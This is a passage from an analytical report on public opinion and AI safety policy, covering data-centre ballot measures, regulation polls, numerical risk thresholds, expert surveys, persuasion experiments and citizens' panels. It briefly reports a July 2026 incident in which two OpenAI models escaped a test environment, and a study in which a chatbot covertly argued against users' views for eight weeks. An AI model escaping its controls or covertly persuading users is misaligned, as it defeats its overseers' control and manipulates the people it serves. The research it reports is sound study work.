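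Residents could perceive most of what they were voting on. An organiser who knocked on doors in northern Florida that autumn said that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), first published by Capital B. Elsewhere people complained of noise, traffic, air pollution, water use and the loss of farmland. Not all of these problems can be perceived directly. Nobody can feel an aquifer falling, and an electricity bill shows that the price has gone up but not why. Still, the bill regularly gives every home a measurement in a familiar unit.

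The limits that voters approved were also in familiar units, such as gallons, dollars and months. None of the measures dealt with how the models running in the data centres behave. Residents of a town that keeps out a data centre can still use, or be harmed by, a model that runs in another state. Analysts cited in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* expected some projects to move elsewhere.

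Local bans have so far had little effect on the overall pace of data center construction. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, more than 300 bans had delayed only three developments, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, while developers expected to bring 38 gigawatts into use by 2027. Even a much larger slowdown would not require AI developers to test or disclose anything.

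### The exception in Harwood

The industry's one win came in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people, where voters rejected a measure by 325 to 105. That measure came closest to providing the tools needed to oversee hidden hazards. It would have required an independent professional review of the technical information about any large industrial project, along with public disclosure, at least one hearing and written findings based on substantial evidence.

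Local accounts cast doubt on reading this as proof that people will vote against a noisy building but not for an independent expert. Applied Digital was already building a large data centre in Harwood, and the measure would not have applied to it. A councillor, Chris Higgins, said the company might still have tried to remove its site from the town, taking the tax revenue with it, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. The mayor said the reviews would cost too much for such a small place and could affect other businesses. He and the local chamber of commerce urged people to vote no.

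Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the measure, blamed the official opposition and the ballot wording, which he said would have made even him vote against it. Other supporters said the campaign against the measure had played a major role, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). The 325 people who voted no may have been protecting their town's income, trusting their mayor, welcoming the data centre or objecting to paperwork, and the vote count does not show which.

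### Whether public attention follows the risk

The pattern of these votes would probably not surprise the policy writer Anton Leicht. In *Seductive Salience*, he argues that AI will become politically important to voters without the most serious risks becoming clear to them. He writes that how unpopular AI becomes may be "only weakly correlated" with the actual state of the risks. He expects it to depend instead on how easily politicians can connect AI to existing grievances, such as prices, jobs and distrust of large companies, and on how strongly people feel about those grievances at the time.

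Leicht argues that the most serious AI risks could get little public attention. AI that helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or that acts unpredictably, may cause little visible trouble until it causes a great deal. Many of the people most inclined to criticise AI also think it is a fraud, so they are poorly placed to warn that it is powerful. He advises settling rules that need technical precision, including those for frontier models, while few voters are paying attention. He admits that the democratic objection to this troubles him, but answers that elected representatives may work out a solution first and let the public judge it afterwards.

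The November results partly support this. Electricity prices are unrelated to whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and a town would have had the same reason to oppose a data centre full of harmless models. But a weak correlation with catastrophic risk does not make the votes mistaken, because people who voted about water did not need a view on frontier models to vote sensibly.

Leicht's advice is harder to accept for hidden hazards. In Buntaine and colleagues' experiment, public complaints about Chinese factories worked far better than private ones. Lawmakers who settled AI rules quietly would hear mostly from the companies, and voters could hardly judge the lawmakers' record later if a failure left no visible trace. Leicht replies that AI policy differs from past fights with industry because supporters of regulation are already well funded and influential.

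He also observes that public anger is better at stopping things than at designing them. The data-centre measures fit this, since a majority can pass a ban even if its members dislike the project for different reasons, while a safety requirement needs agreement on what to require. People complaining in China could point to a legal limit and a published reading. This suggests settling the technical details before the public starts paying attention, as Leicht also recommends, but that does not require keeping the subject quiet.

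### Reasons that a vote count leaves out

One investment analyst called the November elections more of a referendum on AI than on President Trump, while other commentators saw a rebuke to Trump. An NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two, so the result cannot distinguish voters worried about dangerous models from those worried about a substation. In a pre-election survey of Wisconsin voters, data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

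The places that voted were not typical either. More than half of the measures began as citizens' petitions, so they appeared mostly where opponents were already numerous and organised. Winning 40 of 41 contests there does not mean that 98% of American towns would vote the same way. A statewide poll by Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, found that 55% of Ohio adults opposed building data centres in their communities, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). That majority is much narrower than those in the Urbana and Hubbard votes.

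Nobody asked voters in November whether a developer should have to pass an independent audit before releasing a model. The referendums on flood defences suggest that such a measure could win, but floods are familiar to voters, most of whom have seen one, at least on television. Distrust of AI companies might add support. But a strict audit might delay or remove a product that people like, whereas a town that turns away a data centre can keep using chatbots. Opponents could name that loss during the campaign, while supporters could point only to a harm that had not happened.

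## Surveys of what people want from AI safety rules

In the same year as the data-centre votes, pollsters asked Americans about the AI models that run in data centres, and large majorities said they wanted stricter rules. People were much less consistent about who should enforce the rules, and few surveys have asked how much risk the rules should allow.

### Demand for stricter rules

In September 2026, 86% of American adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

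Reuters and the polling company Ipsos surveyed registered voters over six days ending on 5 October. According to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, 62% said that AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, and 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation.

Other pollsters found the same pattern with different questions. In early October, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters on 15–18 May what regulation should prioritize, and 80% chose protecting the public interest over promoting innovation. In a YouGov (2026) poll of 1,099 adults between 31 March and 2 April, 48% said AI should be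 regulated "much more" and 27% said "somewhat more".

These firms sampled different groups and used different methods, so the large majorities they found cannot be due to one pollster's approach. Democrats and Republicans differ more over how worried they are about AI than over whether to regulate it. In September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

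### Opinion before and after the July 2026 incident

Any change in public opinion caused by the July 2026 incident, in which two OpenAI models escaped a test environment, should appear in polls that asked the same question before and after it. One useful baseline is from March, when 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

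| Answer | Pollster | Before July 2026 | After July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could get out of control and threaten humankind | Reuters/Ipsos | about 62% (August 2025) | 62% (October) |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | Quinnipiac University Poll | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September) |
| I want more regulation of AI | Navigator Research | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October) |
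| AI should be a top-five priority for the president and Congress | Navigator Research | 7% (December 2025) | 21% (October) |

Answers to the two questions about danger and harm barely changed. Pessimism in the Quinnipiac series had risen by 11 points in the year before March, well before the incident. Reuters and Ipsos found that the share of people who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. But the September sample was 1,277 people, and chance alone could produce a three-point change.

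The priority people gave to AI changed far more. Navigator's figure was 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October, so most of the rise came more than a month after the July incident. By then an Anthropic researcher had resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, big AI companies had called for a slowdown, and the midterm campaigns were arguing about data centres. Nobody can separate the incident's effect from the effects of these events. Even in October, AI was far behind inflation and the cost of living, which 61% put in their top five.

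Worry may also have grown somewhat while the figure stayed at 62%. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that 61% of Americans already believed in May 2023 that AI could threaten civilisation. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can honestly agree that it "could", so a person who said yes in 2025 and became much more frightened in July 2026 would still say yes in October.

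Fewer people see a risk of human extinction from AI when the question sets a deadline. In October 2025, 25% of the 3,543 Australians surveyed by the polling company Roy Morgan saw such a risk within twenty years. But Australians are not unusually relaxed about AI. The share who think its risks outweigh its benefits rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026, according to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026).

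### Answers that depend on the question

Polls disagree most clearly over who should be responsible for AI. In April 2026 the survey company Verasight asked 2,840 American voters who should be responsible for AI safety, and *91% of U.S. Voters Want AI Regulated* (2026) reports that 43% said the companies developing AI, 28% the government and 26% an independent third party. Six months later, Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts came first with 48%, while a new federal agency got 33% and AI companies 21%. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, asked who should decide how advanced AI develops, technology companies came fourth, behind government regulators and two kinds of scientific organisation.

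These answers conflict less than they seem to. Someone who holds AI companies responsible for safety may not trust them to check themselves, just as a factory owner is responsible for keeping emissions down and an inspector is responsible for checking. Verasight's question allowed only one choice, so respondents could not give both answers. When Fox News asked voters to rate each body separately in May, 54% gave the technology industry "a great deal" of responsibility and 51% gave the same to the federal government. The 43% is therefore weak evidence of support for self-regulation.

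The polls also do not show confidence in government. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reports that 63% of 1,005 voters polled in January lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. This may be why independent experts are a popular choice when polls offer them as an option, although few experts on frontier models are independent of the industry.

Support for a pause varies in the same way. Quinnipiac offered four options in September, and 30% of adults chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. That month the polling firm Data for Progress asked likely voters about a bill in Congress that would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules, and would ban superintelligence. More than two-thirds agreed with it, according to Common Dreams, a progressive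 news site. Presumably many people who would rather slow down than stop will back a pause if the only alternative is to oppose it.

Removing the middle option can have a similar effect. *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first* (Calabrese, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 2,010 people by an Australian campaign for AI safety. Respondents favoured "balanced" rules when that was an option, but 69% chose strict rules when the pollsters removed it.

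Some survey questions are worded in ways that make it hard to say no. In June, 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Few people would object to an off switch in principle, but they might disagree about who should control it, or about what a hospital should do if somebody used it.

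### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

Most of these polls measure whether people want more safety, but not how much would be enough. Regulators in older industries have had to choose a number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), an early proposal for setting such numbers for AI, lists some of the ones they chose.

In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours.

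British nuclear regulation classes a yearly risk of death to a member of the public from a plant as "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between these limits, many industries apply a principle called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires the operator to keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

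The nuclear limits are the same numbers as the two proposals in the imaginary parliament described earlier, but they apply to one person's yearly risk of death, while the parliament was choosing the yearly probability of a catastrophe that kills ten million people. At the parliament's looser limit of 1 in 10,000, the average person's yearly risk of death from such a catastrophe would be only about 1 in 8 million, far below the level British nuclear regulation calls broadly acceptable. A voter choosing between "1 in 10,000" and "1 in a million" therefore needs to know what event the probability refers to and how many people it would affect.

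Koessler and colleagues saw several advantages in setting such limits for AI. A company that sets a limit in advance cannot choose what counts as acceptable after seeing its risk estimate. A common unit, such as expected deaths, also makes it possible to treat cyberattacks and biological weapons consistently. But estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and a strict limit gives a company a reason to produce a low one, the same kind of incentive the hired auditors in Gujarat had.

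Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, which are limits on what a model can do before it needs extra safeguards:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable, such as a maximum rise in the yearly chance of a biological attack.
2. Map the ways in which a model's abilities could lead to that harm.
3. Work out which abilities would push the risk over the limit, and which safeguards would bring it back down.

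Evaluators can then test for the abilities, which is much easier than measuring the risk. The public's choice comes in the first step. Koessler and colleagues called regulators "the most legitimate actors" to make it, since it means weighing harms against benefits and deciding how cautious to be under uncertainty. The second step depends entirely on specialists, whose errors could make a strict public limit lenient in practice.

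*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration assesses the risk of medical devices. The agency combines the likelihood that a device malfunctions, the likelihood that a malfunction harms the patient and the number of patients exposed. Device makers can collect data on all three in clinical trials, but nobody can run a trial to find out how often an AI model helps someone start a pandemic.

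### What Australians said about acceptable risk

Researchers at the University of Queensland surveyed 933 Australians in 2025 for the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA). Noetel (2026), one of the researchers, reported in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Most (80%) would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.

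Half of respondents would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Even if the catastrophe killed everyone, a person with 40 years left to live would lose an average of 0.4 years by taking the deal and gain nearly 20. Those who refused were evidently not deciding by expected years of life. Some may have doubted that the benefits would arrive, while others may have felt, like Beck, that a risk to everyone is different in kind from the same number of separate deaths. The survey answers do not show which of these reasons people had.

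Noetel's headline was that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying. Commercial flights kill about 150 people a year, so the claim amounts to 600,000 expected deaths a year, and Noetel compared it to five Dreamliners crashing every day. The figure rests on forecasters with good records in prediction tournaments, whose lower estimate was a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. This matches the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. Its "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in earlier contests, put the chance of one caused by AI at 2.13%, including a 0.38% chance of human extinction. Those two numbers are enough to rebuild Noetel's ratio:

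1. A 0.38% chance of losing all eight billion people is about 30 million expected deaths.
2. The remaining 1.75% is the chance of losing 10% of humanity, or 800 million people, without extinction. That adds 14 million.
3. The total of 44 million, spread over 75 years, is about 590,000 a year.
4. Dividing by aviation's 150 deaths gives about 3,900.

The tournament's AI specialists estimated a 12% chance of catastrophe and a 3% chance of extinction. Applying the same steps to these estimates gives a ratio of about 28,000, close to the 30,000 that Noetel attributed to AI experts.

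The arithmetic is sound, but the comparison is weaker than the headline suggests. Aviation's 150 deaths are a count of people who died, while AI's 600,000 is an average over possible futures, in most of which the catastrophe never happens. It is therefore misleading to say that Australians "currently face" daily crashes. About two-thirds of the total comes from the 0.38%, a guess about an unprecedented event. The forecasters made it before the release of ChatGPT, and the specialists' guess was eight times higher.

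"As safe as aviation" is ambiguous too. It could mean the same risk per use, the same total deaths per year, or simply that AI should be very safe. Noetel put the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight. If a billion people each used AI once a day at that level of risk, about 12,000 people a year would die, 80 times aviation's total.

The nuclear limits provide a fairer comparison, because they are also expressed as one person's yearly risk of death. Among eight billion people, 600,000 deaths a year is a risk of about 1 in 13,000 per person, which for a British nuclear plant would fall in the middle band, close to the unacceptable end. The specialists' forecast is roughly 1 in 2,000, well over the limit. One plant is much smaller than the whole AI industry, so a regulator might reasonably allow a higher risk from AI, but it would probably still demand large reductions.

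Noetel's broader conclusion is more likely to hold than the exact number. For AI to cause no more than 150 expected deaths a year until 2100, the chance of it killing everyone in that time would have to be below about 1.4 in a million. Even if the superforecasters' estimate of that chance were a thousand times too high, AI would still miss the standard that 94% of respondents chose, at least as measured by expected deaths.

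Other SARA results depend more on the question format. When respondents had to choose, 74% worried that the government would not regulate AI enough and 26% that it would regulate too much. When a similar question let Americans say they were unsure, 41% worried about too little regulation and 27% about too much, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

### Where experts and the public differ

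The public and AI researchers worry about many of the same familiar harms. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares a survey of 4,260 researchers from the summer of 2024 with surveys of the British public from 2023. The three harms both groups chose most often were disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime.

The two groups differed much more over benefits. Among researchers, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the public. More than a third of the public, but fewer than 1% of researchers, saw no way AI could improve people's lives. This matters for deciding how much risk to accept, because people who expect little benefit from a technology have little reason to tolerate its dangers. Researchers may know more about what AI can do, but they also benefit from it,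 and Dahl's argument that technical knowledge does not bring moral understanding applies to them too.

Experts disagree widely about the size of the largest risks. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median probability of 5%, and a mean of 16.2%, that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The audience at the Harvard event described in the paper gave a mean of 50.5% before the event began, but people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are probably more worried than most.

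O'Donovan and colleagues criticised the 2023 survey for treating researchers as if they could predict such things. Their own survey asked researchers what worried them most, and only about 3% named existential risk. The two results don't conflict, since a researcher can put a 5% probability on extinction and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. But a newspaper could cite the first as evidence that experts fear extinction and the second as evidence that they don't. Both samples left out most of the field. About 5% of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues invited completed their survey, and more than three-quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, not at the companies that build frontier models.

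Specialists in AI risk are more alarmed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Saeri, Graham and colleagues, used the Delphi method, in which 272 experts answered anonymously over several rounds and could revise their answers after seeing other people's reasoning. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody acted to reduce them. With practical precautions, the number fell to five, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). Co-author Neil Thompson said that the nuclear power and aviation industries would not tolerate risks at that level.

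That study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. British nuclear limits do not cover an accident's financial losses, so Thompson's comparison holds only for the part of each estimate that concerns deaths. The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills hundreds of millions of people, which partly explains why its forecasters gave much lower probabilities over a much longer period.

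Experts and the public are closer on who should oversee companies. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave the most responsibility to AI developers and to governance bodies such as regulators, and judged users and the general public the most vulnerable. Two-thirds of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues agreed that the people who create AI systems should answer for their effects. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) reports an October 2023 survey in which experts and American voters chose between technology companies, national governments and international bodies as managers of AI risk. Both groups preferred international bodies. Voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than the experts did.

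### Costs and counter-arguments

The biggest weakness of all these surveys is that respondents can support a strict rule without giving anything up. Quinnipiac's question did mention that independent standards might slow AI down, but 64% of Americans already think AI is developing too fast, according to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), so many of them would see a slowdown as a benefit. A harder question would ask people to give up something they want. When Navigator asked what made people most hopeful about AI, half chose its potential in health and science. The 86% figure doesn't show how many people would still support the standards if they delayed a cancer drug by three years.

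Heavy users of AI have more to lose from strict rules, so their answers are some evidence that people could support regulation even if it disadvantaged them. 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, as did 57% of people who said they loved the technology. However, most of them may have assumed that the rules would not affect the products they use.

Support also remains high when poll questions briefly raise at least one counter-argument. Supporters of fast development often warn that China will overtake the United States. Reuters and Ipsos asked in September whether it was more important for the country to develop AI safely or to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 73% chose safety. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that in December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. However, a phrase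 in a questionnaire is much less persuasive than months of advertising, and asking people to choose between safety and speed implies that a country cannot have both.

People can also want safety without supporting the rules that produce it. In Verasight's poll, 57% of American voters wanted significant regulation of AI, but only 47% wanted it for airlines. Strict regulation is a large part of why flying is so safe, and Australians surveyed in SARA wanted AI to be at least as safe as flying. American voters probably still want flying to be safe, but they may think less about regulating an industry that seldom frightens them. In that case, their support for AI rules could fade if the rules worked.

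Most respondents also know little about the institutions involved. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) found that only 9% of Australians had heard of their country's planned AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan. People can say what they want such an institute to achieve without knowing that it exists, but their answers are poor evidence about whether it should be able to block a release or only publish its test results.

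Answers about voting should be read with the same caution. In late September, 71% of American voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). The pollster Tim Malloy paraphrased the choice as one between a candidate who wants to "slow it down a bit" and one who is "more go, go, go" (WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026)). But candidates also have positions on prices, immigration and health care. A voter who prefers the cautious candidate on AI may still vote for the other one because of the cost of living, and the winner would then have little reason to worry about losing that voter over AI.

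## Experiments that inform citizens and let them deliberate

Pollsters usually record what people think before anyone has explained the subject to them. Researchers can find out what an explanation changes by giving it to some people, chosen at random, and not to others. Governments, universities and AI companies have also brought groups of citizens together, sometimes for several weekends, to question experts and give advice.

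### Warnings of catastrophe and worry about present harms

Some critics say that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions about loans. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments in which the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI.

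The headlines about catastrophe made participants more afraid of catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Even after reading them, participants worried more about biased decisions and job losses than about humanity's survival.

The experiments measured individuals' concern, and institutions may behave differently. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open whether warnings of catastrophe draw funding, expertise and regulators' attention away from present harms. A parliament with time for one AI bill a year has to choose its subject, even if voters worry about both.

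Campaigners also cannot tell from people's concern which message will get them to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

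Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the low score to the way people react to an unprecedented danger. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with something they cannot connect to their own lives.

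This kind of test ranks messages against one another, so a message can come last and still persuade people. It also recorded which messages people picked, not whether anyone signed a petition or changed their mind. With only three messages per theme, wording mattered a lot, and one line about an AI therapist who made a user doubt reality lowered the score for the whole mental-health theme. Still, the researchers are worried about extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction message to fail.

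Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children to build demand for rules on AI in general. That could work, but voters who mobilise over jobs may get a law that covers only jobs. The test does not show that their support would carry over to evaluating AI models for biological weapons risks.

In July and August 2025, researchers at the University of Maryland presented 1,202 American adults with a proposed safety requirement for AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job. The government or an approved outside body would test these programs, and any that failed "would not be approved for general use" (Program for Public Consultation, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* questionnaire, 2025). Participants read a briefing, then five arguments for the requirement and five against.

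In the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 79% of respondents favoured the testing requirement after considering arguments for and against it. Between 77% and 84% found each supporting argument convincing, and between 59% and 69% found each opposing one convincing. This is better evidence of considered support than most polls offer, because experts from both sides had checked the arguments, and the last one before the vote was against the proposal. But respondents voted only once, so we can't tell how far the arguments changed their views. The tests would also look for bias, lawbreaking and weak security, which are easier to explain in a 20-minute survey than the risk of a pandemic.

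### Learning about AI from AI

Many people who want to know whether AI is dangerous will ask a chatbot. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive AI is in conversation. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 typed conversations. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI system or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

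| Persuader | Rise in agreement, in points, relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. They later practised for eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, but still trailed the AI by about four points.

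Hackenburg and colleagues attributed the AI's advantage over the debaters mainly to volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12.

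The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relationship with whether the listener felt lied to (a correlation of 0.05). This is a particular problem for hidden hazards, because people who cannot sense a danger cannot check a chatbot's claims about it against their own experience.

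Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of a chatbot's effect remained after one month.

People in these experiments had agreed to hear a political argument, which few chatbot users do. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use by randomly assigning 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two had an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

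Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that the superhuman persuasion measured in studies has not led to visible influence outside them.

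AI safety may be an exception to this reassuring result. A person who asks a chatbot whether AI companies need stricter rules has started the debate, so the conversation could be more like the open one than the covert one. The chatbot's maker also has a stake in the answer, and much depends on how it instructs the model. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a chatbot told to argue for a side moved opinion, while one that only discussed the issue had no detectable effect.

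Warning people that an AI system is biased may not be enough. Researchers asked 2,500 people to write about issues such as the death penalty with help from a biased AI system, and the writers' views moved towards its position whether or not they had been told about the bias, according to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) offers more hope for a short lesson. Comparing several chatbots would help less than it seems to, because the companies that make them compete but would all have to follow the same rules. Agreement among the chatbots could be like agreement among Goldman's followers, who repeat a guru's view. Lawmakers could require companies to publish the instructions their chatbots follow on AI policy and let outsiders check the chatbots' answers.

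Volunteers can do some of the testing of AI systems. In August 2023, more than 2,200 people at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas tried to make eight chatbots misbehave, and one student got a chatbot to agree that 9 plus 10 is 21. Volunteers are good at finding faults that anyone can recognise in a conversation, such as invented facts or insults. They cannot tell whether instructions for making a pathogen would work, so public tests like this reveal little about the most serious hidden hazards.

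### How a citizens' panel works

A citizens' panel gives people more time and a chance to hear experts who disagree. Organisers usually invite thousands of people at random, then draw again from those who accept so that the final group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. Members get a briefing, question specialists, talk in small groups led by trained facilitators, and write and vote on recommendations. A deliberative poll has the same early stages, but participants fill in the same questionnaire before and after the discussions instead of writing joint recommendations. Researchers then compare their answers with those of a control group that did not take part.

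Belgium's 2024 panel is one of the best documented on AI. Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU that spring, and its foreign ministry asked 60 residents how AI should develop in Europe. According to the Belgian presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), organisers posted 16,200 invitations, 1,170 people accepted, and a second draw selected the 60. Each participant received €320, and parents could use free childcare. Only three people dropped out over the three weekends.

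On the first day, members watched demonstrations of 15 uses of AI in fields from health to defence. They chose their own themes, and academics, business people and officials answered their questions. On the last weekend, another group of experts criticised the draft, and members voted on each of nine key messages, which passed almost unanimously.

Members were surprised to learn that the EU's AI Act treated deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) as low risk, and asked for them to be classed as high risk. They wanted the EU to be able to force companies to withdraw AI systems that broke its rules. They also said that humans must stay responsible for decisions in war. The members admitted that they had not reached a fully developed view on economic power, and suggested a separate panel.

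On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8, and worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, even though the panel warned of rising unemployment in its own text. Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of these changes came from the discussions. The programme may also have encouraged optimism, because demonstrations show what an application does well but not its hidden hazards.

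The organisers chose not to explain how the technology works. They wrote that citizens' expertise is "social and human, not technological" and worried that technical advice would soon be out of date. This was reasonable for a panel about Europe's general direction, but it made the panel unlikely to produce a recommendation about testing frontier models.

Timing also limited the panel's influence. EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, four days before members presented their results, so the request about deepfakes came too late to change the Act. Members had asked decision makers to follow up on their work, and complained that the Belgian media had shown little interest.

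### Panels on laws, AI agents and chatbot rules

In October 2025 Stanford University researchers held a deliberative poll on Colorado's law about AI systems that make decisions in areas such as hiring, health care and housing. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Participants discussed consumers' rights and the legal duties of companies that make or use these systems. The law did not cover chatbots or other generative AI. Colorado has since repealed and replaced the law.

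The next month, the same laboratory brought together 503 people in the United States and India to discuss AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Meta, Microsoft, PayPal and other companies helped organise it. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. They became more open to riskier uses with safeguards such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action.

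Outside academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing for balance, which is a real protection, but the choice of questions also matters. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), the guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where they see the most value in them. A participant who thought companies should not yet sell agents would have had to challenge the premise of these questions.

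Companies have also asked the public to help write rules for their models. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Participants submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a document of values and rules that a developer trains its model to follow. About half of its content overlapped with the constitution Anthropic's staff had written.

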